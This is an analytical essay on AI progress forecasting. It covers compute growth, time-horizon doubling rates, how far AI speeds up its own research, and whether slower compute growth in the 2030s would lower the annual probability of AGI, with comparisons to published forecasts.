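In January, METR (2026) put the doubling time at 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. The last figure is lower partly because of a new set of tasks, which lowered the scores of older models and raised those of newer ones. With the old tasks, it was 109 days. Experts had completed only five of the 31 longest tasks, and METR estimated the times for the rest.

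Measurement probably doesn't explain all of the acceleration. Epoch AI found that models trained to reason improved two to three times as fast as other models on three of four measures. The fourth showed no acceleration.

The ratio between progress and compute growth isn't fixed. If the time horizon were proportional to compute, a change from seven-month to four-month doublings would require R&D compute to grow about eightfold a year instead of 3.3-fold. But OpenAI's total compute grew only about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, and the share that went to R&D fell.

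Reinforcement learning is the most likely reason progress sped up. It took a tiny share of training compute in 2024 and now takes more than half. If its share rose from 1% to 50% in two years while total training compute grew fivefold a year, compute for reinforcement learning would have grown 35-fold a year. Its share can't rise that much again, so the post *METR Time Horizons* predicts that progress will return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. By September, progress hadn't clearly slowed.

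The mismatch has different consequences for the 2030s depending on its cause:

- If the shift to reinforcement learning was a one-time gain, the old ratio returns, and compute growth of 1.5-fold a year gives a doubling time of about 20 months.
- If the new ratio lasts, the same compute growth gives a doubling time of about 12 months. That would still be three times as long as today's.
- If AI itself has started to speed up research, compute growth is no longer the only thing that matters, and the model's central assumption fails.

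Labs may also find another method as productive as reinforcement learning. 80,000 Hours points out that such discoveries have come every year or two, and argues that they will continue while compute and research talent keep rising. That leaves open how often they would come if compute and talent rose more slowly.

### How long before a slowdown shows?

AI progress would slow a few years after compute growth does. One commenter on *Slowdown After 2028* expected a sharp slowdown in 2029 to become obvious only around 2031 or 2032, because labs would still be learning to run much larger training jobs on their latest chips, and researchers would still have ideas to test with the compute they had.

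The same commenter guessed, with low confidence, that if labs stopped adding both compute and staff, the rate of algorithmic progress would halve after two or three years.

Whitfill and colleagues' equations allow a check on this. If g is the growth rate of A, then

dg/dt = g × (λ × growth in E − β × g)

If compute growth suddenly dropped from 3.3-fold to 1.5-fold a year, training compute would immediately grow more slowly, but algorithmic progress would slow gradually. The table shows the growth rate of effective compute as a share of its old rate. With λ = 1, twice as many experiments make algorithms improve twice as fast. The commenter's guess corresponds to a λ of about 0.35.

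| Years after the drop | λ = 1 | λ = 0.35 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 66% | 66% |
| 1 | 47% | 56% |
| 2 | 41% | 50% |
| 5 | 36% | 42% |
| Eventually | 34% | 34% |

In both columns, most of the slowdown comes within two years, when progress loses about half its speed, but noticing it would take longer. METR's 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon ran from 170 to 729 minutes, a range of about two doublings. At one doubling every 20 months, that range covers more than three years of progress. The commenter's dates of 2031–2032 for noticing a sharp slowdown in 2029 seem reasonable, and a gradual taper would be even harder to spot.

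### Could more research labour replace the missing compute?

In an appendix, Whitfill and colleagues add researchers to the model. Algorithmic progress then depends on E^(1−α) × L^α instead of E alone, where L is research labour and α is about 0.67 at OpenAI. If staff numbers kept growing 1.6-fold a year, halving compute growth would slow time-horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%.

Human hiring makes little difference because it is slow, but AI labour could grow much faster. With researchers included, the growth of effective compute is

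[1 + (1−α) × λ/β] × growth in compute + (α × λ/β) × growth in labour

The table applies this formula to compute growth of 1.5-fold a year. The past pace is based on assumed growth of 3.3-fold a year in compute and 1.6-fold a year in staff. The first column uses the cited estimate of 0.95 for λ/β. The second uses 1.8, the value needed to explain the 3.5-fold yearly algorithmic progress that Whitfill and colleagues estimate for the past.

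| Research labour | Share of past pace, λ/β = 0.95 | Share of past pace, λ/β = 1.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Stops growing | 29% | 26% |
| Grows 1.6-fold a year, like past staff | 45% | 49% |
| Grows 3.2-fold a year | 68% | 83% |
| AI does all of it | 79% | Keeps accelerating |

The third row roughly corresponds to the AI Futures Project's projection for coding. According to 80,000 Hours, the group thinks AI has made coders at AI companies about twice as productive, and that on the current trend they will be 20 times as productive in 2028 as they would be without AI. Coding is only part of research, so total research labour would grow more slowly.

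The last row assumes that the number of AI researchers grows in step with effective compute, since better algorithms let the same chips run more of them. With the lower value, α × λ/β is 0.64. A 10% gain in efficiency gives 10% more AI researchers, who eventually produce a further gain of 6.4%, then 4.1%, and so on. These shrinking gains total about 27%, so further progress still depends on new chips. If α × λ/β is above 1, each gain is larger than the last. Forecasters call this a software intelligence explosion, and Whitfill and colleagues assume in their main model that it doesn't happen.

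We can't tell from the data which column is right. The dividing line corresponds to past algorithmic progress of about 2.9-fold a year, and Whitfill and colleagues' 95% interval for that figure runs from about twofold to 37-fold. The formula also doesn't account for AI researchers becoming smarter as well as more numerous. Including that would favour the second column.

### Do experiments limit AI research anyway?

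Both columns assume that enough labour can make up for any shortage of compute. Sceptics doubt this because researchers usually have to run an experiment to find out whether an idea works, and a million AI researchers sharing the same chips would spend most of their time waiting for compute. Ideas also get harder to find, so each discovery would take more experiments.

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) sets out the argument in the form that economists use:

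speed of progress = [½ × K^ρ + ½ × L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

K is compute and L is cognitive labour, both equal to 1 today. If ρ is negative, each input limits how much the other can contribute. If compute stays at today's level, even unlimited labour can then raise the speed of progress to at most 2^(−1/ρ) times today's.

| ρ | Maximum speed with today's compute |
|---|---|
| −1 | 2× |
| −0.4 | 6× |
| −0.2 | 32× |
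| −0.1 | 1,024× |
| 0 | No limit |

Epoch AI used a value of about −0.4, based on US manufacturing, and concluded that an explosion would end before software became ten times as efficient. Economists' estimates range from −1.2 to −0.15.

Forethought, a research organisation studying the transition to advanced AI, thinks the true value is probably between −0.2 and 0. The manufacturing estimates come from cases where the ratio of labour to capital changed by about a factor of two, while automated research could change it by many orders of magnitude. The estimates also measure only the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter or faster. And as algorithms get more efficient, a lab can run more experiments on the same chips.

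A sceptic can object that only experiments close to the size of a full training run are informative, and a lab with fixed compute can't run more of those. Forethought replies that algorithms kept improving over the past ten years, even though training runs grew faster than the supply of chips, so the world's chips could run fewer of these experiments.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) weakens that reply. It finds that some innovations save much more compute in large models than in small ones. Much of the measured progress may therefore come from larger compute budgets rather than new ideas. If so, small experiments would miss some of the best improvements, and algorithms would have improved more slowly if training runs had not grown.

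Forethought's overall estimate is a 10–40% chance that software alone could raise effective compute 100,000-fold in under a year despite these bottlenecks.

Even a smaller speed-up would matter in the 2030s, and compute would still be growing then. If ρ is −0.2 and AI labour becomes almost unlimited, research could go up to 32 times as fast as with today's labour, but only as a one-time gain. After that, the research input could grow only as fast as compute, as Whitfill and colleagues assumed. Their model could therefore hold for later years even if it is wrong about the years when AI takes over research.

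### How much does AI speed up research now?

The best evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent 11 weeks at the company, interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR concluded Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times, and the estimate drops to 1.4 times when it includes models from all developers.

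METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of it. Outsiders can't check this properly, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

The 80% may be too high. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a lab whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more compute for experiments, and that this extra compute accounts for much of the speedup. In Tadepalli's formula, software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If AI doubles research labour and the lab doubles its R&D compute to match, research goes twice as fast. The extra labour alone would make it only 1.46 times as fast, so AI accounts for less than half of the increase.

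This doesn't contradict METR's finding about training compute, since Tadepalli also counts compute for experiments. But if AI needs matching compute to speed up research this much, the gains will shrink in the 2030s, just when compute becomes harder to add. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, but compute will still be growing fast during that year.

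In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) interprets METR's report as showing that Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, a doubling of the pace of progress plausibly due to AI. Cotra adds that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. But a single doubling is little evidence that the acceleration will compound. AI still couldn't make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, although Anthropic's researchers told METR they saw early signs of such contributions.

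Estimates of how much AI helps individual researchers are mostly lower than the figures for code output. Anthropic's staff were producing eight times as much code, and METR (2026) calculated that if coding had taken half of their time, their total output would be 8^0.5, or about 2.8, times as high. Respondents to a METR (2026) survey said AI tools had made their work twice as valuable in March 2026, up from 1.3 times a year earlier, and expected 2.5 times by March 2027.

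Growth from 2 to 2.5 is only 1.25-fold a year. If staff also kept growing 1.6-fold a year, as in the past, research labour would double every year. By the formula above, progress would then continue at about 50–60% of its past pace if compute grew 1.5-fold a year. But people are poor judges of their own productivity, and respondents may be underestimating the next generation of models.

AI is also much better at doing research than at deciding what research to do. For METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) included tasks that call for judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). If people still have to choose research directions,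 AI labour can't grow as freely as the last row of the labour table assumes.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) finds a similar gap in data from inside the labs. At 80% reliability, the task lengths estimated from METR's benchmark are 33 times those that AI completes in OpenAI's own work, and 41 times those at Google. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings. If the time horizon for real work also doubled every four months, it would reach today's benchmark level in 20 months, but if it doubled every 20 months, that would take more than eight years. Slower compute growth would therefore delay AI much more on messy real-world research than on the well-defined tasks where it is already strong.

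## Would slow, steady compute growth remove the predicted fall in annual AGI probability?

Slow, steady compute growth probably wouldn't remove the predicted fall. If compute grows only 1.5-fold a year in the 2030s, the conditional annual probability of AGI (the chance that it arrives in a given year if it hasn't arrived before) should still fall by about 40–70%, other things being equal. The probability would hold steady only if AGI needed just a few more orders of magnitude of effective compute than labs will have in 2030, or depended mainly on something other than compute.

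### How growth turns into probability

Suppose AGI needs a fixed but unknown amount of effective compute. The chance that labs reach it in any one year is roughly

conditional annual probability ≈ r × q

where r is the number of orders of magnitude of effective compute gained that year, and q is the chance of AGI per order of magnitude, given none so far. If q is 10% and r is 1.08, the result is 10.8%. The exact formula for a constant q, 1 − (1 − q)^r, gives 10.7%, so the shortcut is good enough here.

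Forecasts of chips, power and money affect only r. Whether slower growth lowers the yearly chance also depends on q.

By 80,000 Hours' figures, training compute now grows fourfold a year and algorithms improve threefold, which adds up to 1.08 orders of magnitude a year. If compute grew only 1.5-fold a year, it would contribute 0.18 orders of magnitude instead of 0.60. The total would be 0.65 if algorithms kept improving threefold a year, and 0.32 if they slowed in proportion to compute. The higher total is plausible only if AI takes over much of the research.

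| Growth in compute | r if algorithms keep pace | r if algorithms slow in proportion | Rise in q needed to offset the slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4× (now) | 1.08 | 1.08 | None |
| 2× | 0.78 | 0.54 | 1.4× to 2× |
| 1.75× | 0.72 | 0.44 | 1.5× to 2.5× |
| 1.5× | 0.65 | 0.32 | 1.7× to 3.4× |
| 1.3× | 0.59 | 0.20 | 1.8× to 5.3× |

The fall is a little smaller if the starting point is total AI compute, which grows threefold a year, instead of training compute. Slowing that growth from threefold to 1.5-fold a year lowers r by 32–63%.

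The last column is easier to judge as a distance. If AGI is equally likely to lie anywhere in the next N orders of magnitude, q is 1/N. With r at 1.08, a yearly chance of 11% means AGI lies within the next ten orders of magnitude. To get the same 11% in 2031, a forecaster would have to believe AGI lay within the next three if r were 0.32, or within the next six if r were 0.65.

### Does a gradual decline help?

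A gradual decline helps only slightly more than a sudden drop to the same rate. Suppose r is 1.08 from the start of 2027. On one path, it drops to 0.32 at the end of 2030. On another, it stays at 1.08 through 2028, then declines in equal steps to 0.32 in 2034. The table compares these with three other paths, and the last column assumes q stays at 10%.

| Path | Orders of magnitude gained by end of 2030 | By end of 2034 | By end of 2040 | Chance of AGI by end of 2040 |
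|---|---|---|---|---|
| No slowdown | 4.3 | 8.6 | 15.1 | 80% |
| Sudden drop to 0.65 | 4.3 | 6.9 | 10.8 | 68% |
| Taper to 0.32 | 3.9 | 6.0 | 7.9 | 56% |
| Sudden drop to 0.32 | 4.3 | 5.6 | 7.5 | 54% |
| Stall, with no growth after 2030 | 4.3 | 4.3 | 4.3 | 37% |

The taper starts earlier than the stall, so compute is lower under the taper in 2030. It catches up by the end of 2031 and finishes 0.4 orders of magnitude ahead, which adds two percentage points to the chance of AGI by 2040. If growth settles at 0.65 instead of 0.32, that chance rises by 14 points.

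People who raise the tapering objection are right that AGI is much more likely if compute growth tapers than if it stalls. But nearly all of that benefit comes from the growth that continues through the 2030s, and the annual chance of AGI still ends up 70% lower than now if q doesn't change.

### Where could the threshold lie?

So far q has been constant. It changes over time if the compute that AGI needs has an upper limit, because every year without AGI rules out some of the smaller amounts. How much this helps depends on where the threshold is likely to be.

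In the first example, the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere in the ten orders of magnitude above the level at the end of 2026. In the second, it lies just beyond 2030 levels, between 4.5 and 6 orders of magnitude above the 2026 level. The table gives the conditional probability for each year.

| Year | Even over ten, sudden drop | Even over ten, taper | Just beyond 2030, sudden drop | Just beyond 2030, taper |
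|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 11% | 11% | 0% | 0% |
| 2030 | 16% | 12% | 0% | 0% |
| 2031 | 6% | 11% | 9% | 9% |
| 2032 | 6% | 11% | 23% | 42% |
| 2034 | 7% | 7% | 43% | 89% |
| 2040 | 11% | 13% | AGI has arrived | AGI has arrived |

With the even spread, a sudden drop cuts the yearly chance from 16% to 6%, and the chance doesn't return to its 2027 level until 2040. With the taper, it stays at 11–12% until 2032, even though r has almost halved by then, because q rises as labs rule out smaller amounts of compute. It then dips to 7% in 2034 and returns to 11% in 2039. Among the results that don't require AGI to be close, this one supports the tapering objection most. Still, the chance would have reached 23% in 2032 without a slowdown, so the taper only hides the loss for a few years.

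If the threshold lies just beyond 2030 levels, the yearly chance rises steeply in the early 2030s on either path. The middle of the range comes in late 2031 without a slowdown, in early 2033 with a taper and in late 2033 with a sudden drop, so slower growth delays AGI by only one or two years. People who say that labs might fall just one model generation short have this case in mind.

The result is the opposite if the threshold is far away, say between 10 and 15 orders of magnitude above the 2026 level. At today's pace, labs would cross that range between 2036 and 2040. If growth suddenly dropped to 0.32 orders of magnitude a year, they would cross it between around the start of 2049 and the end of 2064. The yearly chance of AGI is zero both just before and just after 2030, so it doesn't fall, but AGI comes decades later.

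Few people hold any of these views in a pure form. The second example gives AGI no chance before 2031, but most people who make the scaling-window argument think AGI by 2030 is quite likely. They put much of their probability on compute thresholds below the 2030 level, which leaves less for thresholds just above it. Someone who gives AGI a 40% chance by 2030 has 60% left for everything else, including the distant thresholds and the possibility that more compute isn't enough.

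### Does failure raise or lower q?

Two models in Davidson's *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* make q move in opposite directions. One gives a 4% probability to the AGI compute threshold falling in each of the 20 orders of magnitude between 10^21 and 10^41 operations, and the remaining 20% to larger amounts. The lower end is enough to run a human brain for two weeks, the minimum for checking that an AGI works. The upper end is an estimate of all the computation in animal nervous systems during evolution.

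Grok 4's training used 5 × 10^26 operations, so labs have tried 5.7 of the 20 orders of magnitude. That leaves 77% of the original probability, so q is 4% ÷ 77%, or 5.2%. If training compute grew another 2,000-fold, to 10^30 operations, without AGI, q would rise by only a fifth, to 6.3%. To offset even the milder 40% fall in r, labs would have to reach about 10^34 operations without finding AGI.

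The other model counts every 1% increase in compute without AGI as a failed trial, which lowers the estimate. In one version, Davidson assumes that AGI had a 50% chance of arriving by the time training used as many operations as a human brain performs in 30 years, about 10^24. For the next order of magnitude, the rule gives approximately

q = 1 ÷ (m + n + 1)

where m is the number of orders of magnitude at which AGI had a 50% chance, here 18, and n is the number already tried. By Davidson's figures plus the growth since 2020, n is about 21, counting from one dollar's worth of compute in 1956. That makes q 2.5%. Four orders of magnitude later it would be 2.3%.

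Both values of q are low by today's standards because Davidson deliberately left out evidence about how capable AI systems had become. The changes in q are more informative than its levels. Ruling out smaller amounts of compute raises q by perhaps 20% over the next few orders of magnitude, and learning from failure lowers it by perhaps 10%. Neither change is close to the 70–240% increase needed to offset growth of 1.5-fold a year.

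Only evidence from the AI systems themselves could change q that much. If AI could complete month-long software projects in 2028 and year-long ones in 2030, forecasters would have good reason to think little was missing. But if those systems still weren't AGI, forecasters would also have reason to suspect that the missing abilities, such as learning on the job or handling vague goals, don't improve much with compute. The same evidence would give reasons both to raise q and to lower it, and which effect is larger is a matter of judgement.

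### What if AGI depends on time, ideas or experience?

Slower compute growth wouldn't lower the yearly chance of AGI if that chance depended only on the passage of time. In Davidson's central calendar-year model, each year since 1956 is a trial, and the first had a 1 in 300 chance of success. After 70 failures, the chance is 1 in 370, or 0.27% a year. After ten more, it is 0.26%.

A model based on calendar time gives a steady but tiny annual chance of AGI. In 2021, Davidson's central estimate for AGI by 2036 was 4% with calendar years as trials, 8% with researcher-years and 15% with compute. The compute estimate was highest because compute was about to grow quickly. A forecaster who gives AGI a 10% chance per year now because compute is growing fast therefore can't switch to a time-based model in 2031 and keep the 10%.

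New ideas are a more realistic way to keep the annual chance of AGI steady. According to 80,000 Hours, fundamental advances such as deep learning and the transformer, the design behind today's language models, have happened about once a decade. If AGI needed exactly one more and such advances came at random at that rate, the chance would be 9.5% every year, however fast compute grew.

But advances may not keep coming at the same rate if growth in research slows. Suppose progress depends on the percentage growth in all the research ever done. If staff numbers have been growing 1.6-fold a year, the past year's work makes up 37.5% of the total. If staff numbers then stop growing, total research grows 37.5% in the next year instead of 60%, then 27%, and only 9% in the tenth year. By then, annual growth measured in orders of magnitude is more than 80% lower than it was at 60%. A model based on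 ideas therefore also predicts a fall in annual AGI probability, unless AI does the work of the researchers who would otherwise have been added.

Cheaper compute could partly make up for this. Even if the largest training runs barely grow, many universities and small companies in the 2030s will be able to afford experiments that only a leading lab can afford today. More people could then look for a different approach. This is a good reason not to expect the annual chance of AGI to fall to zero, though most of these researchers would have far less compute than the leading labs.

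AI might also need experience that it can get only by working in the real world for years. If the required amount is unknown and experience grows with the number of chips running AI, then the yearly chance of AGI falls when chip growth slows, as in the compute model. But if AGI requires feedback from long projects, the yearly chance could rise in the 2030s, because more compute doesn't shorten the wait for results. AI agents became widely useful in early 2026, so the first of them to run a five-year project couldn't learn its outcome until 2031.

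These views can be combined by adding a term to the relation:

conditional annual probability ≈ r × q + s

where s is the yearly chance from everything that doesn't depend on compute growth. Suppose the chance is now 12%, with 8 points from compute growth and 4 from other sources. At 1.5-fold growth, it falls to 8.8% if algorithms keep pace and 6.3% if they don't. To keep the fall below a tenth, compute growth would have to supply less than a quarter of today's chance in the first case and less than a seventh in the second. That is hard to square with how closely AI progress has followed compute since 2019.

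### What do Todd's own numbers imply?

80,000 Hours gives three rough scenarios. Todd puts 40% on a fast one, in which AI with transformative effects arrives within the next few years, and 30% on a medium one, in which it arrives before 2036. The remaining 30% covers everything later, including a long period in which AI remains a useful tool.

The scenarios' dates are vague. The fast scenario could happen as soon as next year, and the medium one begins if transformative systems "are not reached by 2029". The table shows three ways to read these dates. All three start in January 2027 and end the medium scenario in December 2035.

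| Last year of the fast scenario | Unconditional chance per year, fast | Unconditional, medium | Conditional chance per year, fast | Conditional, medium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 20% | 4% | 23% | 9% |
| 2029 | 13% | 5% | 16% | 11% |
| 2030 | 10% | 6% | 12% | 13% |

The unconditional chance falls sharply on every reading. The conditional chance drops from 16% to 11% if the fast scenario ends in 2029, the most natural reading, but rises slightly if it ends in 2030. It differs from the unconditional chance because only 60% of the original probability is left when the medium scenario starts, and half of that falls within the scenario.

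The fall from 16% to 11% is much smaller than the "substantial" one the article's text predicts. It is also smaller than the relation predicts for 1.5-fold growth, which is a drop from 16% to between 5% and 9% if q stays constant. For the figure to be 11%, q has to rise by between 15% and 140%. Todd seems to assume some such rise, since the medium scenario describes labs that are already close when growth slows and reach an automated coder in the early 2030s.

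The numbers are too rough to prove much either way. Todd says they can move by 25 percentage points depending on the day. Moving ten percentage points of probability from the fast scenario to the medium one turns the fall from 16% to 11% into a rise from 11% to 13%. The numbers also refer to AI with transformative effects, which could arrive several years before AGI. In one version of the medium scenario, the step from automated coder to AGI takes 3–10 years.

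### Do published forecasts show a fall?

Forecasts built on compute models show the annual probability falling. In a 2023 model, Epoch AI drew a compute threshold at random and assumed that transformative AI would arrive once effective compute passed it. In the model, spending on training grew quickly until it reached a fixed share of world output, and algorithms also had an upper limit. The model gave a 57% chance of transformative AI by 2030, 85% by 2050 and 91% by 2100. That is about 11% a year until 2030, 5% a year from 2031 to 2050 and 1% a year after that.

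The AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) forecasts when an automated coder will arrive, meaning an AI so good that the leading company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. The group's model gives a 70% chance by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. One of the forecasters thought the model was too confident and lowered these to 60% and 80%. The lower figures imply that, if an automated coder has not already arrived, its chance of arriving is 24% a year until 2030 and 13% a year over the following five years.

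Individual researchers' forecasts are harder to interpret. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research put the chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 at a bit below 30% in the organisation's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Greenblatt gave a median of 2030 or 2031 for the same milestone. Together, these forecasts imply an annual chance of about 12% until the end of 2028 and 11–16% from then until the median date. The annual chance doesn't fall, but compute will probably still be growing fast for most of that time.

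Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports that Ege Erdil, now at Google DeepMind, gives about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029. Erdil's median for full automation is 2040. These milestones differ, since full automation may require robots that can do physical work. If they were the same event, the 20% figure would imply that the yearly chance falls from about 10% to 4%. In the conversation, however, Erdil gave 10–20% over the next three years, and the lower figure would imply a rise from 3% to 5%. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, arguing the other side, put the chance of an explosion before 2029 above 50%.

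The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts from a much larger group. In April and May, its panel of AI experts gave a median 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, they give a 25% chance that it happens by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in forecasting contests, also gave an 80% chance, with a median year of 2047.

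Multiplying these by 80% gives an expert forecast of a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. The table shows this forecast and the two compute-based ones as yearly rates.

| Forecast | Milestone | Conditional chance per year, first period | Second period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2023 model | Transformative AI | 11% until 2030 | 5%, 2031–2050 |
| *Q2.5 2026 timelines update*, one forecaster | Automated coder | 24% until January 2030 | 13% until January 2035 |
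| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | AGI | 1.6% until 2039 | 2.6%, 2040–2050 |

The falls in the first two rows are close to what the relation predicts, but they aren't independent evidence for it, because Epoch AI's model contains the relation and the AI Futures Project's model includes slower growth in compute. Epoch AI warned that models of this kind can overstate the chance of very long timelines, because they extend past trends without accounting for how investment responds to progress.

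Part of the fall comes from lowering the estimate after each year without AGI, and it would appear even if compute growth never slowed. A forecaster who considers a 20% and a 5% yearly chance equally likely would start at 12.5% and drop to 9.5% after five years without AGI. The AI Futures Project says its later probability is spread over so many years both because the distribution has a long tail by design and because compute and human labour grow more slowly in the later years.

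The expert panel's estimate of the yearly chance of AGI rises after 2039 and then stays at about 2.7% until 2065. That is some evidence against a brief peak in the yearly chance, but the first forecast period, which ends in 2039, is too long to show what the panel expects around 2030. A chance of 3% a year until 2030 followed by 1% a year would give the same total by 2039 as a steady 1.6%. The panel also used a demanding definition, under which AI has to outperform 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

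The panel's AGI estimates for the early years are probably too low as well. Its median expert expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by 2030. At the recent pace, models would reach that level in early 2027. If the experts raised their estimates for the next few years to match and left the later ones unchanged, their forecast would start to show a fall in annual probability too.
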